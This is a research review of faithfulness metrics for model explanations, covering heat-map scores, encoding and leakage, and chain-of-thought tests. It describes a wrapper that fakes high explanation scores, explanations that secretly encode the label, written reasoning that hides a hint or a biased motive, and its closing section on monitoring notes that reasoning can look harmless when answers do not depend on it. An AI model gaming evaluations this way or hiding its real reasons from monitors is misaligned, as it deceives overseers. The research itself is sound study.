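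In their example, a model is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Its confidence is 0.4 without the marked words, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The wrapper replaces the 0.4 with 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7. The wrapper outputs 1 on the marked words alone, so sufficiency is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 (lower is better).

These are the best values possible for that review. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives a combined score in which the confidence on the complete text cancels out:

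comprehensiveness − sufficiency = f(y | R alone) − f(y | x without R)

Both terms on the right are probabilities, so the combined score cannot exceed 1, and the wrapper reaches 1 whenever the detector is right. The trick is so effective because the combined score depends only on the outputs for the two altered texts, which the wrapper can set freely.

Hsia and colleagues marked the top 10% of words in film reviews and obtained these results:

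| Source of the marked words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

With the wrapper, randomly highlighted words scored far better than LIME did without it. (The paper gives the same six figures for random words on BoolQ, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.) Comprehensiveness had more room to improve than sufficiency, because the original model was still 77.7% confident on average without the marked words and already 85.8% confident on the marked words alone. The wrapper cut the 77.7% to 1.6%.

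The detector chose the right case for 85 to 94% of the film-review inputs. For LIME on BoolQ, it was right 99.8% of the time, and the combined score reached 1.00. When the detector mistakes a complete text for an altered one, the prediction can change. These mistakes didn't affect accuracy on the film reviews, but they lowered one fact-checking model's F1 score from 90.7 to 89.2. LIME also queries the model on altered texts, so the wrapper leaves its explanations unchanged only if the detector classifies those texts as complete.

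The wrapped model differs from the original in that its confidence collapses when the marked words are removed, but both carry out the same computation on a complete review. An explanation of that prediction should therefore be equally faithful to both, yet the score changes from 0.18 to 0.89. Counterfactual training would not prevent this, because someone could still train a detector to recognise the shortened texts. Hsia and colleagues also cite an earlier wrapper, by Slack and colleagues, that made LIME and SHAP give false explanations by hiding a model's use of a sensitive feature. In the present case, only the explanation's score is misleading.

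### A full stop for positive, a comma for negative

In some systems, one network, the selector, picks a few words as evidence, and a second, the predictor, makes its prediction from those words alone. Suppose the selector keeps a full stop whenever it classifies a review as positive and a comma whenever it classifies it as negative. The predictor can learn this code and answer perfectly, although punctuation is no evidence of what the reviewer thought. This is an example of encoding, in which the choice of features reveals the prediction.

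This can happen without anyone intending it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines systems trained to predict accurately while selecting few features. It proves that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under this objective selects at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input itself and encodes the label in the position of the feature it selects. Images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels and only ten classes, so there are enough positions to encode every label. A system named L2X, allowed only one pixel per image, classified these digits with 96.0% accuracy.

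Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a separate evaluator model, to detect encoding. During training, a simulated coin toss determines whether each feature is kept or hidden, and the evaluator learns to predict the true label from the remaining features. The tosses don't depend on the image, so there is no code to learn. The evaluator is then given the features chosen by a selector. If its accuracy is far below the system's own, the selection probably carried a code. Their explanation method, REAL-X, trains its selector with a predictor of the same kind.

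| Method, on handwritten digits | System's own accuracy | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Predictions from L2X's single pixels were little more accurate than guessing among ten digits. About half of the chest X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so the first three methods, which scored between 51.7% and 54.0% under EVAL-X, were also close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays and almost always put REAL-X first, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible.

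ROAR's retraining cannot replace this check, because a model trained on one method's selections can learn what the method encodes in them, just as the original predictor did.

### Words that go with the answer

Hsia and colleagues found a simple way to avoid detection by EVAL-X. They counted how often each word appeared in positive and in negative training reviews. To "explain" a positive prediction, they marked the words in the review with the highest ratio of positive to negative use. The procedure uses no information about the model except its answer. They counted an explanation as detected if accuracy under EVAL-X was more than 10% below the model's 92.5%.

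| Words marked | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under EVAL-X | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

EVAL-X caught explanations of one or five words but missed those of ten or more. Someone with access to the evaluator can get even a one-word explanation past it by finding a word in the review on which the evaluator gives the desired answer. Without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and combined their votes to produce explanations, which passed when they had 50 words or more.

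Whether the word-counting method encodes depends on the definition. Hsia and colleagues say that an explanation encodes if it was produced using only the predicted label. But a word such as "superb", unlike the full stop, is evidence that a review is positive, so EVAL-X correctly scored it as informative. Like ROAR, though, EVAL-X relies on a separate model, so it cannot show whether the model being explained used that word.

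### What the choice itself reveals

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a more precise definition. An explanation encodes if its choice of features predicts the label better than the values of those features do. For example, a system that diagnoses either pneumonia or a cold might give an explanation that shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour otherwise. A reader can infer that pneumonia is likely from seeing that the explanation shows height, even though height itself is unrelated to pneumonia.

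One of their examples can be worked through in full. Three features a, b and c are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label equals a nine times out of ten, and if c is 0, it equals b nine times out of ten. An explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. Suppose it shows that a is 1:

P(label = 1 | a = 1) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.70

P(label = 1 | a = 1 and the explanation chose a) = 0.90

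The difference comes from c, which determined the choice but was not shown. A blood test for heart injury can play the same role. An abnormal result makes a heart scan relevant to the patient's prognosis, while a normal one may make a chest X-ray more relevant. An explanation that shows only the scan leaves out the blood test result that made it relevant.

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for a score. A score detects encoding weakly if the explanations with the highest possible score never encode. It detects encoding strongly if every encoding explanation scores below every explanation that doesn't encode. They proved that EVAL-X meets only the weak standard and ROAR meets neither. Their own score, STRIPE-X, starts from EVAL-X and subtracts a penalty:

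STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the label that the choice adds to the values)

EVAL-X here is the average log probability that the evaluator gives the true label. With a perfect evaluator and α = 20, the value they used in experiments, the example gives these scores (higher is better):

| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, with a or b as needed | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
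| a or b as needed, without c | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If an explanation may show only one feature, the encoding explanation scores highest under EVAL-X. When Puli and colleagues let REAL-X, the method designed to avoid encoding, select one of four patches of an image, it produced encoding explanations across the whole dataset, as in the second row.

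They also asked Llama 3 to judge reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The prompt told the model to select every word it had used to reach its judgement. In more than 70% of cases it selected the correct adjective but left out the second sentence, which determines what the adjective describes. The reviews are artificial and the model is old, but no one had trained it to encode its judgement in the words it selected.

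Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, use a stricter definition. Label leakage means that the choice of features adds information about the label, much as in Puli and colleagues' definition. Feature leakage means that it adds information about the features left out. They proved that a selector avoids both only if

P(selection | selected values) = P(selection | all values and the label)

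To avoid leakage, nothing outside the selected features may influence which features are selected. L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X were tested on an artificial problem small enough to calculate the best accuracy possible without leakage. All four exceeded it, so all four leaked. TabNet predicted perfectly from an average of two features, although the label depended on ten.

Their leak-free alternative reveals features one step at a time and bases each step only on what it has already revealed, so it chooses the first feature without seeing any of the input. If it may reveal only one feature, and all combinations of values can occur, it cannot adapt that choice to the input, which is a serious limitation. Leave-one-out puts "superb" first in a review partly because no other word there has a larger effect, so its ranking also leaks information about the hidden words. Forbidding all such leaks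 would rule out most ordinary heat maps.

A milder form of leakage affects LIME and SHAP. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) point out in *Don't be fooled* that these methods explain one answer at a time and give low scores to words that support a different answer. In their hypothetical example, a hospital note says a patient "denies chest pain", and the chance of readmission is 55%. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may seem to be 80%. Such omissions improve the sufficiency score, because raising the model's confidence counts as better than preserving it exactly. Leaving out "dull" had this effect in the invented film review.

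One proposal is to choose features that keep the probabilities of all answers close to their original values. Methods of this kind ranked first on heart recordings and retinal images when judged by an evaluator like EVAL-X, but LIME and a version of SHAP ranked first on hospital notes. Someone may still want to explain a single answer, for example to find the parts of a molecule that make it kill bacteria.

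### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

Zhou and Shah (2022) argue in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that if a high score really means a good explanation, one should search directly for the explanation with the highest score. If it doesn't, there is little point in using the score to compare LIME with SHAP. For some scores, the winning method is obvious, such as leave-one-out when an explanation marks a single word. Similarly, Sarpong and Commey note that some researchers check whether attributions add up to the change in the model's output, a test that every method with completeness passes automatically.

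Zhou and Shah searched for the ranking with the best combined score, averaged over every number of removed or kept words. A sentence of 19 words, the average length in their film-review data, has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings. Beam search can build a ranking from the top because the score is a sum over steps, and each step depends only on which words come first. It tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best beginnings, tries each remaining word in second place, and continues until every word is ranked. A final adjustment uses leave-one-out to mark the words that count against the prediction.

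| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search took 4.37 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME took. Keeping only one beginning at each step took 0.38 seconds and still scored 0.697.

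Beam search was expected to do well on the score it optimized, so Zhou and Shah looked for signs that it had exploited that score. They first tried four other measures. Beam search changed the prediction by removing the fewest words, 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. Removing only the word it ranked highest changed the prediction in 25.0% of sentences, against 25.5% for LIME and 26.4% for leave-one-out. It did worse than LIME on a third measure, which compares the ranking with the effect of removing each word alone (0.438 against 0.527).

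The fourth measure adds words from least to most important and checks whether confidence rises steadily. Random rankings scored highest, at 0.599, while beam search scored 0.423. Zhou and Shah blame the measure, because a good ranking puts words that oppose the prediction at the bottom, so confidence should fall at first and rise later.

All four measures are also removal tests, so an explanation that exploited the model's reaction to broken sentences might do well on them too. Zhou and Shah tested for this more directly by adding random noise to the word ranks. If a word ranks highly only because the model reacts unusually to one fragment, small changes in the ranking should lower the score sharply. Beam search's scores fell slightly faster than the other methods' on some measures, but it still scored best on the measure it targeted, even when the noise had swapped many words.

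They also trained models on data with planted evidence, so they knew which words mattered. They assigned the labels at random, then inserted words or sentences that revealed the label, or replaced common words according to the label. In some versions they altered only the examples in one of the two classes. The table shows what share of the planted words each method ranked at the top.

| Planted evidence | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Gradient |
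|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, both classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| One word, one class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| A sentence, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| A sentence, one class | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Replaced words, both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Replaced words, one class | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Beam search did best when deleting the planted sentence turned a text of one class into a text of the other. This happens when only positive texts contain a planted sentence, because removing it leaves an ordinary negative text. When both classes contain one, removing it leaves a text that belongs to neither class, and beam search did worse than LIME and even the plain gradient, which had a combined score of only 0.218. A method can therefore score much higher than another without being better at finding the real evidence.

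The method also ranks features without estimating how much each one matters. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a third measure of faithfulness, infidelity, which tests how well the numbers in an explanation predict changes in the model's output. Ranks from 1 to 19 are not meant to predict those changes. All these results come from short film-review sentences, so they don't show how well the search would work on long documents.

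### Faking a score, stumbling on one and using one

The experiments support different conclusions about the scores because they differ in what the optimiser could change. Hsia and colleagues changed the model and left the explanation unchanged. L2X adjusted both together. Zhou and Shah changed only the explanation.

Someone who builds a model for the purpose can fake high scores. A lender that gave a regulator both its credit model and the comprehensiveness scores for its explanations could use a wrapper to inflate those scores. The regulator could not detect the wrapper from the scores alone and would have to examine the system itself.

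Ordinary optimisation can also produce high scores for explanations that contain no evidence, as the one-pixel explanations show. In that case the selector and predictor were trained together, and the inflated score was the predictor's accuracy on the selected features, which is closely related to sufficiency. Results for fixed models are mixed. Input reduction cut a question down to "did", which has excellent sufficiency. Zhou and Shah's search mostly found sensible words, but it had to do well on both scores at every length, which makes such accidents less likely.

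The scores can still be informative. When a single planted word determined the answer, the explanation with the best score always ranked that word first, while a random ranking did so only 6 or 7% of the time. Hsia and colleagues conclude only that the scores are unsuitable as benchmarks. Researchers competing to lower the error on ImageNet had to build better vision systems, but they could win a competition on comprehensiveness by using a wrapper, without improving the explanations.

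### Direct optimisation in 2026

Researchers still use the scores as benchmarks. *CID* (2025) introduces a method for ranking features and uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on two medical datasets to support its claim that the method is more faithful. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) makes the score the training objective.

They work with images and use two curves. The insertion curve shows the model's confidence as pixels appear in order of importance, and the deletion curve shows it as they disappear. Their final score is the area under the first minus the area under the second, the counterpart of the combined score for text. Beam search over every pixel would be far too slow, so they train a second network to produce the ranking:

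1. The network gives every pixel of a training image a score.
2. The procedure draws a number k at random and keeps the k pixels that rank highest after some random noise.
3. It fills the other pixels with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random noise, chosen afresh each time.
4. It runs the classifier on the result and adjusts the ranking network to raise the confidence in the original answer. The classifier itself never changes.

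Since the procedure draws k at random, the average result estimates the area under the curve. Training requires gradients, but the ranking has to be discrete, so the procedure uses a smooth approximation of the selection when it adjusts the network.

Across four image classifiers, the method, Ra-NEM, averaged 0.494, while RISE, which hides random parts of an image thousands of times, averaged 0.422. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds per image and RISE almost 13. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but only fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect it did worse there because its trained network predicts a ranking without testing it on the image, and so sometimes marks the wrong area.

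They defend the target by pointing out that most researchers already accept it and that their own tests vary both the replacement rule and the number of pixels. The rule affects the score. On one classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blurring, though it outperformed the two methods compared with it in both cases. It also needed to remove the smallest share of an image to change the prediction, and its heat maps changed least when the researchers added slight noise to the input. When they randomised the classifier's weights, the heat maps changed almost completely, as heat maps that depend on the classifier should.

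None of these tests compares a heat map with evidence known in advance. The classifier stays fixed, so it cannot learn a code together with the ranking network, as L2X's predictor did with its selector. But the ranking network could still learn which sparse patterns of pixels make the classifier confident, like those Carter and colleagues found near the borders of photographs. The classifier may not rely on these patterns when it is given the whole picture.

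## Testing written reasoning by whether the answer changes

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and this chain of thought reads like an explanation in plain words. Unlike a heat map, it may also help cause the answer, because the model takes the text as input when it answers. Researchers can therefore alter the text, ask for the answer again and see whether it changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four such tests, which later work has adapted.

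### Four ways to disturb the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues mainly tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One question said that 30% of an invented people own a TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose 7.2%. The four tests work as follows:

- Cutting short: keep only the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and ask for the answer each time.
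- Added mistake: another model rewrites one sentence wrongly, and the tested model continues from there. When "24%" became "20%", it worked out 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.
- Filler: rows of dots replace the reasoning.
- Paraphrase: another model, which can't see the question, rewords the beginning, and the tested model continues.

Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes to it test for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after reaching its conclusion. Filler tests whether the model benefits only from the extra computation a longer text allows. Paraphrase tests whether the wording carries a hidden code, like the full stop and comma in the earlier example of encoding. Accuracy did not rise with filler and hardly changed with paraphrase, which is evidence against both the extra-computation and hidden-code explanations.

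The results for post-hoc reasoning varied widely between tasks. Each score below is the share of changed answers, averaged over the points at which the researchers cut or altered the text. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Task | Cutting short | Added mistake | Accuracy without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 → 43% |
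| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 → 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 → 96% |

A model can rely on its written reasoning, meaning that its answer depends on it, without benefiting from it. On LogiQA the model relied on its reasoning fairly often but gained almost nothing from it, and on HellaSwag it did worse with the reasoning than without it.

Lanham and colleagues also compared answers with and without reasoning across model sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, models relied less on reasoning as they grew and as the sums became easier. The researchers concluded that larger models often give less faithful reasoning.

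### Probability, log probability and answer flips

Counting changed answers misses cases in which the model only becomes less sure. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, use three measures. Let z be the model's confidence in its answer after its own reasoning, and z′ the probability of the same answer after the disturbance:

change in probability = z − z′

change in log probability = log z − log z′

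answer flip = 1 if another answer is now more probable, otherwise 0

Three invented cases show how the measures can disagree.

| z → z′ | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 → 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.50 → 0.30, with a rival at 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.98 → 0.01 | 0.97 | 4.58 | 1 |

The fall in probability can never exceed z, so this measure is biased against models that were less sure to begin with. For this reason, Resck and colleagues mainly use the log probability, although saturation can still hide an effect when the model stays almost certain. In their data, the two continuous measures ranked the answers almost identically.

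### The same questions in eight languages

Resck and colleagues studied whether models rely more on their reasoning when they have less knowledge. They used 1,347 multiple-choice questions in English and in professional translations into Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Four of the eight subjects, including medicine and world religions, mainly require knowledge, while the rest, including formal logic and college mathematics, mainly require reasoning. They estimated how much training text is available in each language by counting tokens in a large web collection, which contains about 66 million times as much English as Yoruba.

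They hypothesize that a model working in English can often recall a fact and ignore its written reasoning, while in Yoruba it cannot recall the fact and has to follow that reasoning. A maths problem needs working out in any language, so the amount of training text in the language should matter less for maths.

They tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Aya families. Their versions of the tests kept only the first third of the reasoning, turned every character into a dot, replaced one word with its opposite, or reworded the first three quarters. The table shows how much further the log probability fell with each tenfold reduction in the text available in a language.

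| Disturbance | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | +0.08 | −0.24 |
| Filler | +0.15 | −0.08 |
| Added mistake | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Paraphrase | +0.22 | +0.03 |

On knowledge questions, reliance rose as text became scarcer, and the rise was statistically significant for every disturbance except truncation. There was no significant rise on reasoning questions.

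The clearest result is that, on knowledge questions, a one-word mistake in the reasoning lowered the probability of the original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. These figures count any fall of more than about 1% of the starting probability, so most answers stayed the same. On world religions, where language had the strongest effect, 2% of answers changed in English and about 10% in Yoruba. The models relied on their reasoning for more questions in languages with less text, but when a mistake did have an effect, it was not significantly larger in those languages.

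A flipped answer in the paraphrase test can count for or against the reasoning, depending on how the paraphrase is interpreted. The rewordings changed so much of the text that they flipped 16% of answers, twice as many as the one-word mistakes did. Lanham and colleagues would take a flip after a faithful rewording as a sign of a hidden code, which would count against the reasoning. Resck and colleagues treat their paraphrases as damage to the text, so they count a flip in the reasoning's favour.

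### Confidence between and within languages

If a model relies on its reasoning because it lacks knowledge, its least confident answers should rely on that reasoning the most. This pattern appeared between languages but was nearly absent within them. In tests with one-word mistakes on knowledge questions, the correlation between a language's average log probability for the final answer and its average reliance was −0.97, while the correlation within a single language was −0.01. Across all 216 combinations of measure, disturbance, type of confidence and type of question, the average strength of the correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them.

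This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups disappears or reverses inside each group. Low confidence in a particular Yoruba answer is therefore almost no help in telling whether that answer depended on the reasoning. One possible reason is that Resck and colleagues measured confidence after the model had written its reasoning. By then, a model may be certain of an answer it could not have given beforehand, so its final confidence may be a poor guide to what it could have recalled.

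Confidence also can't explain why knowledge and reasoning questions differ. It fell at almost the same rate on both as text became scarcer, but reliance rose only on knowledge questions.

The main weakness of the study is the quality of the Yoruba data. The models produced usable reasoning and an answer for 97% of questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba, where their accuracy was 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. The model that inserted the mistakes often changed more than one word. When Resck and colleagues kept only clean one-word edits, the models' reliance on their written reasoning still rose significantly for knowledge questions as text became scarcer, but the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions was no longer significant. Swahili and Yoruba also account for most of the range in available text.

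### Reliance is not faithfulness

Resck and colleagues use "faithfulness" for what their tests measure, but they acknowledge that whether the answer depends on the written reasoning is only one part of faithfulness. An answer can depend on a misleading account of how the model reached it, or be unaffected by an accurate one. Four invented cases show the possible combinations of dependence and accuracy.

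| Case | Does the answer depend on the text? | Is the account accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| A model recalls that Canberra is the capital of Australia and writes that it remembers this | No | Yes |
| A model adds a long list of numbers step by step and uses each subtotal | Yes | Yes |
| A model dislikes an applicant's surname, writes "too little experience" and bases its rejection on that sentence | Yes | No |
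| A model rejects the applicant for the surname at once and adds "too little experience" as a pretext | No | No |

The tests give a bad score to the honest account about Canberra and a good one to the misleading sentence about experience. Planting an error in the reasoning causes a similar problem. A model that copies a wrong subtotal into its answer scores as faithful, while a model that notices and corrects the error scores as unfaithful, although it read the text more carefully. Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and they had no independent way of knowing how the model reached its answers.

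Easy questions make low scores almost inevitable. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. It must therefore have been right both times on at least 92% of questions, and two right answers to the same question are the same answer. In general,

share of answers that reasoning changes ≤ (error rate without reasoning) + (error rate with reasoning)

On ARC Easy, the answer can change on at most 4% + 4% = 8% of questions, however the model reasons. On AQuA, the error rates are 72% and 57%, which add up to more than 100%, so there is no limit. A larger model that makes fewer mistakes will therefore tend to look less faithful, even if its written reasoning is just as accurate.

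Bentham and colleagues express this concern in the title of a 2024 paper, *Chain-of-thought unfaithfulness as disguised accuracy*. It also applies to the study by Resck and colleagues, where accuracy falls from English to Yoruba as well. When they kept only correct answers, for knowledge questions the rise in reliance halved, from 0.16 to 0.08 for each tenfold reduction in text, and was no longer significant. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions remained significant. Accuracy may therefore explain part of the language effect but probably not all of it.

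Tests with hints have a counterpart to the misleading sentence about experience. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the hint, they call its reasoning unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) applied the filler test to reasoning that had failed the hint test. They replaced all of the reasoning with three dots and counted it as faithful if the model then changed its answer.

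They argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If the hint alone had fixed the answer, erasing the reasoning would not have changed it. But a changed answer shows only that the hint acted partly through the text. A reader of that text would still not learn that the hint influenced the answer, just as the rejected applicant would not learn about the surname. The filler test and the hint test detect different faults, so passing one does not make up for failing the other.

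### Comparison with expert labels

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such tests with human judgements. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains of thought, written by four models, as faithful or unfaithful. They looked for signs such as skipped steps or arguments for only one option. In the disturbance tests, a chain counted as unfaithful if the answer stayed the same.

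The figures below show agreement with the experts, averaged over the four models on the logic and algebra questions. A score of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A language model judges the whole chain | 0.50 |
| A language model checks each step | 0.30 |
| Added mistake | 0.26 |
| Paraphrase | 0.13 |
| Removing steps | 0.09 |
| Cutting short | 0.05 |
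| Random labels | −0.05 |

Adding mistakes did best on algebra, reaching 0.54 for a Llama model, but averaged 0.05 on biomedical questions. Shen and colleagues explain that each step of a calculation usually depends on the one before, so a mistake carries through to the answer. Reasoning about facts often contains sentences that the answer does not depend on.

These results are weaker evidence against the disturbance tests than they seem. The experts saw only the text, not the process inside the model, so their labels partly measure plausibility. The judge that did best also read the text and had nearly the same definitions as the experts.

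Some labels are questionable too. One chain traced "coma" to a Greek word for deep sleep and ended with the conclusion that it was never an abbreviation. The experts called this unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion follows naturally from the Greek origin.

Accuracy seems to affect the experts' labels and the disturbance test scores in opposite directions. The experts labeled 23% of the chains with right answers unfaithful, compared with 52% of those with wrong answers. A model that easily recalls the right answer will usually score badly on a disturbance test, but an expert may well label its reasoning faithful.

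According to *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by Zaman and Srivastava found that using filler and cutting the reasoning short were among the most reliable tests of written reasoning. But cutting the reasoning short performed close to chance in FaithCoT-Bench, so how reliable a test appears depends heavily on the standard used to check it.

### Decorative reasoning

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a simpler test to 16 models, including commercial ones. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it reached the same answer, which they call sufficiency. (High sufficiency here means that the sentence was enough, unlike the sufficiency score for heat maps.) Their overall score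 is

necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

| Model | Film reviews: necessity / sufficiency | Maths: necessity / sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% / 98.2% | 8.8% / 80.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% / 79.5% | 1.4% / 90.9% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% / 96.8% | 15.7% / 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% / 44.3% | 91.3% / 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% / 1.6% | 87.5% / 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty distinguish three modes of reasoning. Reasoning is "genuine" if it improves accuracy and individual steps matter, "scaffolding" if it improves accuracy but no particular step matters, and "decoration" if it doesn't improve accuracy and no particular step matters. They found that most general-purpose models produced decoration or scaffolding. They credit the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. However, they classed Grok-4 as lacking such training based on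 its behavior, which makes that part of the argument circular.

They anticipate the objection that a model may have several lines of reasoning, so that removing a sentence from one leaves the others intact. They argue that with k independent lines, necessity can be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would require an implausible 1,000 lines. But two lines that each support the answer are enough to reduce necessity to zero, as in the review that contained "superb", "moving" and "funny". A low score therefore can't show whether the reasoning is decorative or just redundant.

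Some of the high scores are also suspicious. A film review is either positive or negative, so even a random reply to a single sentence would match the original answer about half the time. Replies from o4-mini matched only 1.6% of the time. The model may often have given no usable answer, which the test would count as a change. Kimi-K2.5 similarly got 0% of the reviews right when it had to answer without reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and concluded that it can't do the task without reasoning, but guessing would have got about half right.

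### Training models to raise the scores

Wang, Yao and colleagues trained models to rely on their written reasoning. Their method, CASE, includes training examples in which wrong reasoning leads to a wrong answer, so that the model learns to follow the reasoning. CASE also prevents the trained model from attending directly to the question when it answers, though it can still attend to the answer options.

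On ARC Easy, this raised a Llama model's filler score, the share of answers that change when dots replace the reasoning, from 0.042 to 0.636. Accuracy rose slightly, from 92.2% to 94.4%. Blocking the view of the question alone raised the filler score to 0.610, while training alone raised it only to 0.078. Much of the gain is unsurprising, since a model that can see neither the question nor the reasoning has little information to answer from. The answers do depend on the reasoning, whereas Hsia and colleagues' wrapper only inflated the scores, but this does not show that the written account became more accurate. Information about the question can still reach the answer through the network's internal values for the reasoning text.

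Basu and Chakraborty tried rewarding a model whenever removing a step changed its answer. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 maths problems. The model earned a better average reward than models trained by other methods, but the reward doesn't measure whether an explanation is accurate. They also required a measure of the effect of removing a step to stay above −0.05, which was meant to guarantee that training preserved the model's reliance on its steps. That measure can never be negative, so the requirement has no effect. The measure stayed at about 0.0000035, which suggests that removing a step still made almost no difference to the answer probabilities.

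### Herrewijnen's critique and the case for monitoring

Herrewijnen and colleagues reject disturbance tests for all explanations that language models give of their own answers, including chains of thought. Besides the sensitivity to wording and the use of stored knowledge described earlier, they note that a model's answers and explanations can vary randomly between two runs on the same prompt. This conflicts with an assumption behind the tests, identified by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

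Better experiments can correct much of the error caused by random variation and wording. Researchers can run the model again with its reasoning untouched, or make a harmless edit, and subtract the share of answers that change anyway. If 12% of answers change after a planted mistake and 9% change after a harmless edit, only the difference of 3 percentage points is evidence that the model relies on the content. Resck and colleagues avoided random variation by having the model always choose its most probable next token.

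Stored knowledge is a more serious objection to calling the score faithfulness, as the Canberra case shows. It is a much weaker objection to using the score to measure reliance, because Resck and colleagues wanted to find out whether the model used its reasoning or its memory.

The strongest argument for the tests is their use in monitoring, where a person or another model reads the reasoning to catch mistakes or harmful plans. If the answer does not depend on the text, the text can look harmless whatever the model does. A monitor therefore has good reason to check whether the answer depends on the text, even if the result is weak evidence about the text's accuracy. Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most informative in languages with little training text, where researchers have checked it least. For monitoring, a low score is less worrying on an easy question than on a task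 the model should be unable to do without writing out the steps.

Written reasoning must also reveal what influenced the answer, and it may not do so even when the model relies on it. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched five models for features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Switching off these shared features lowered the probability of the answer far more than switching off the same number of random features. But the written reasoning did not always mention the concepts that the shared features represent.

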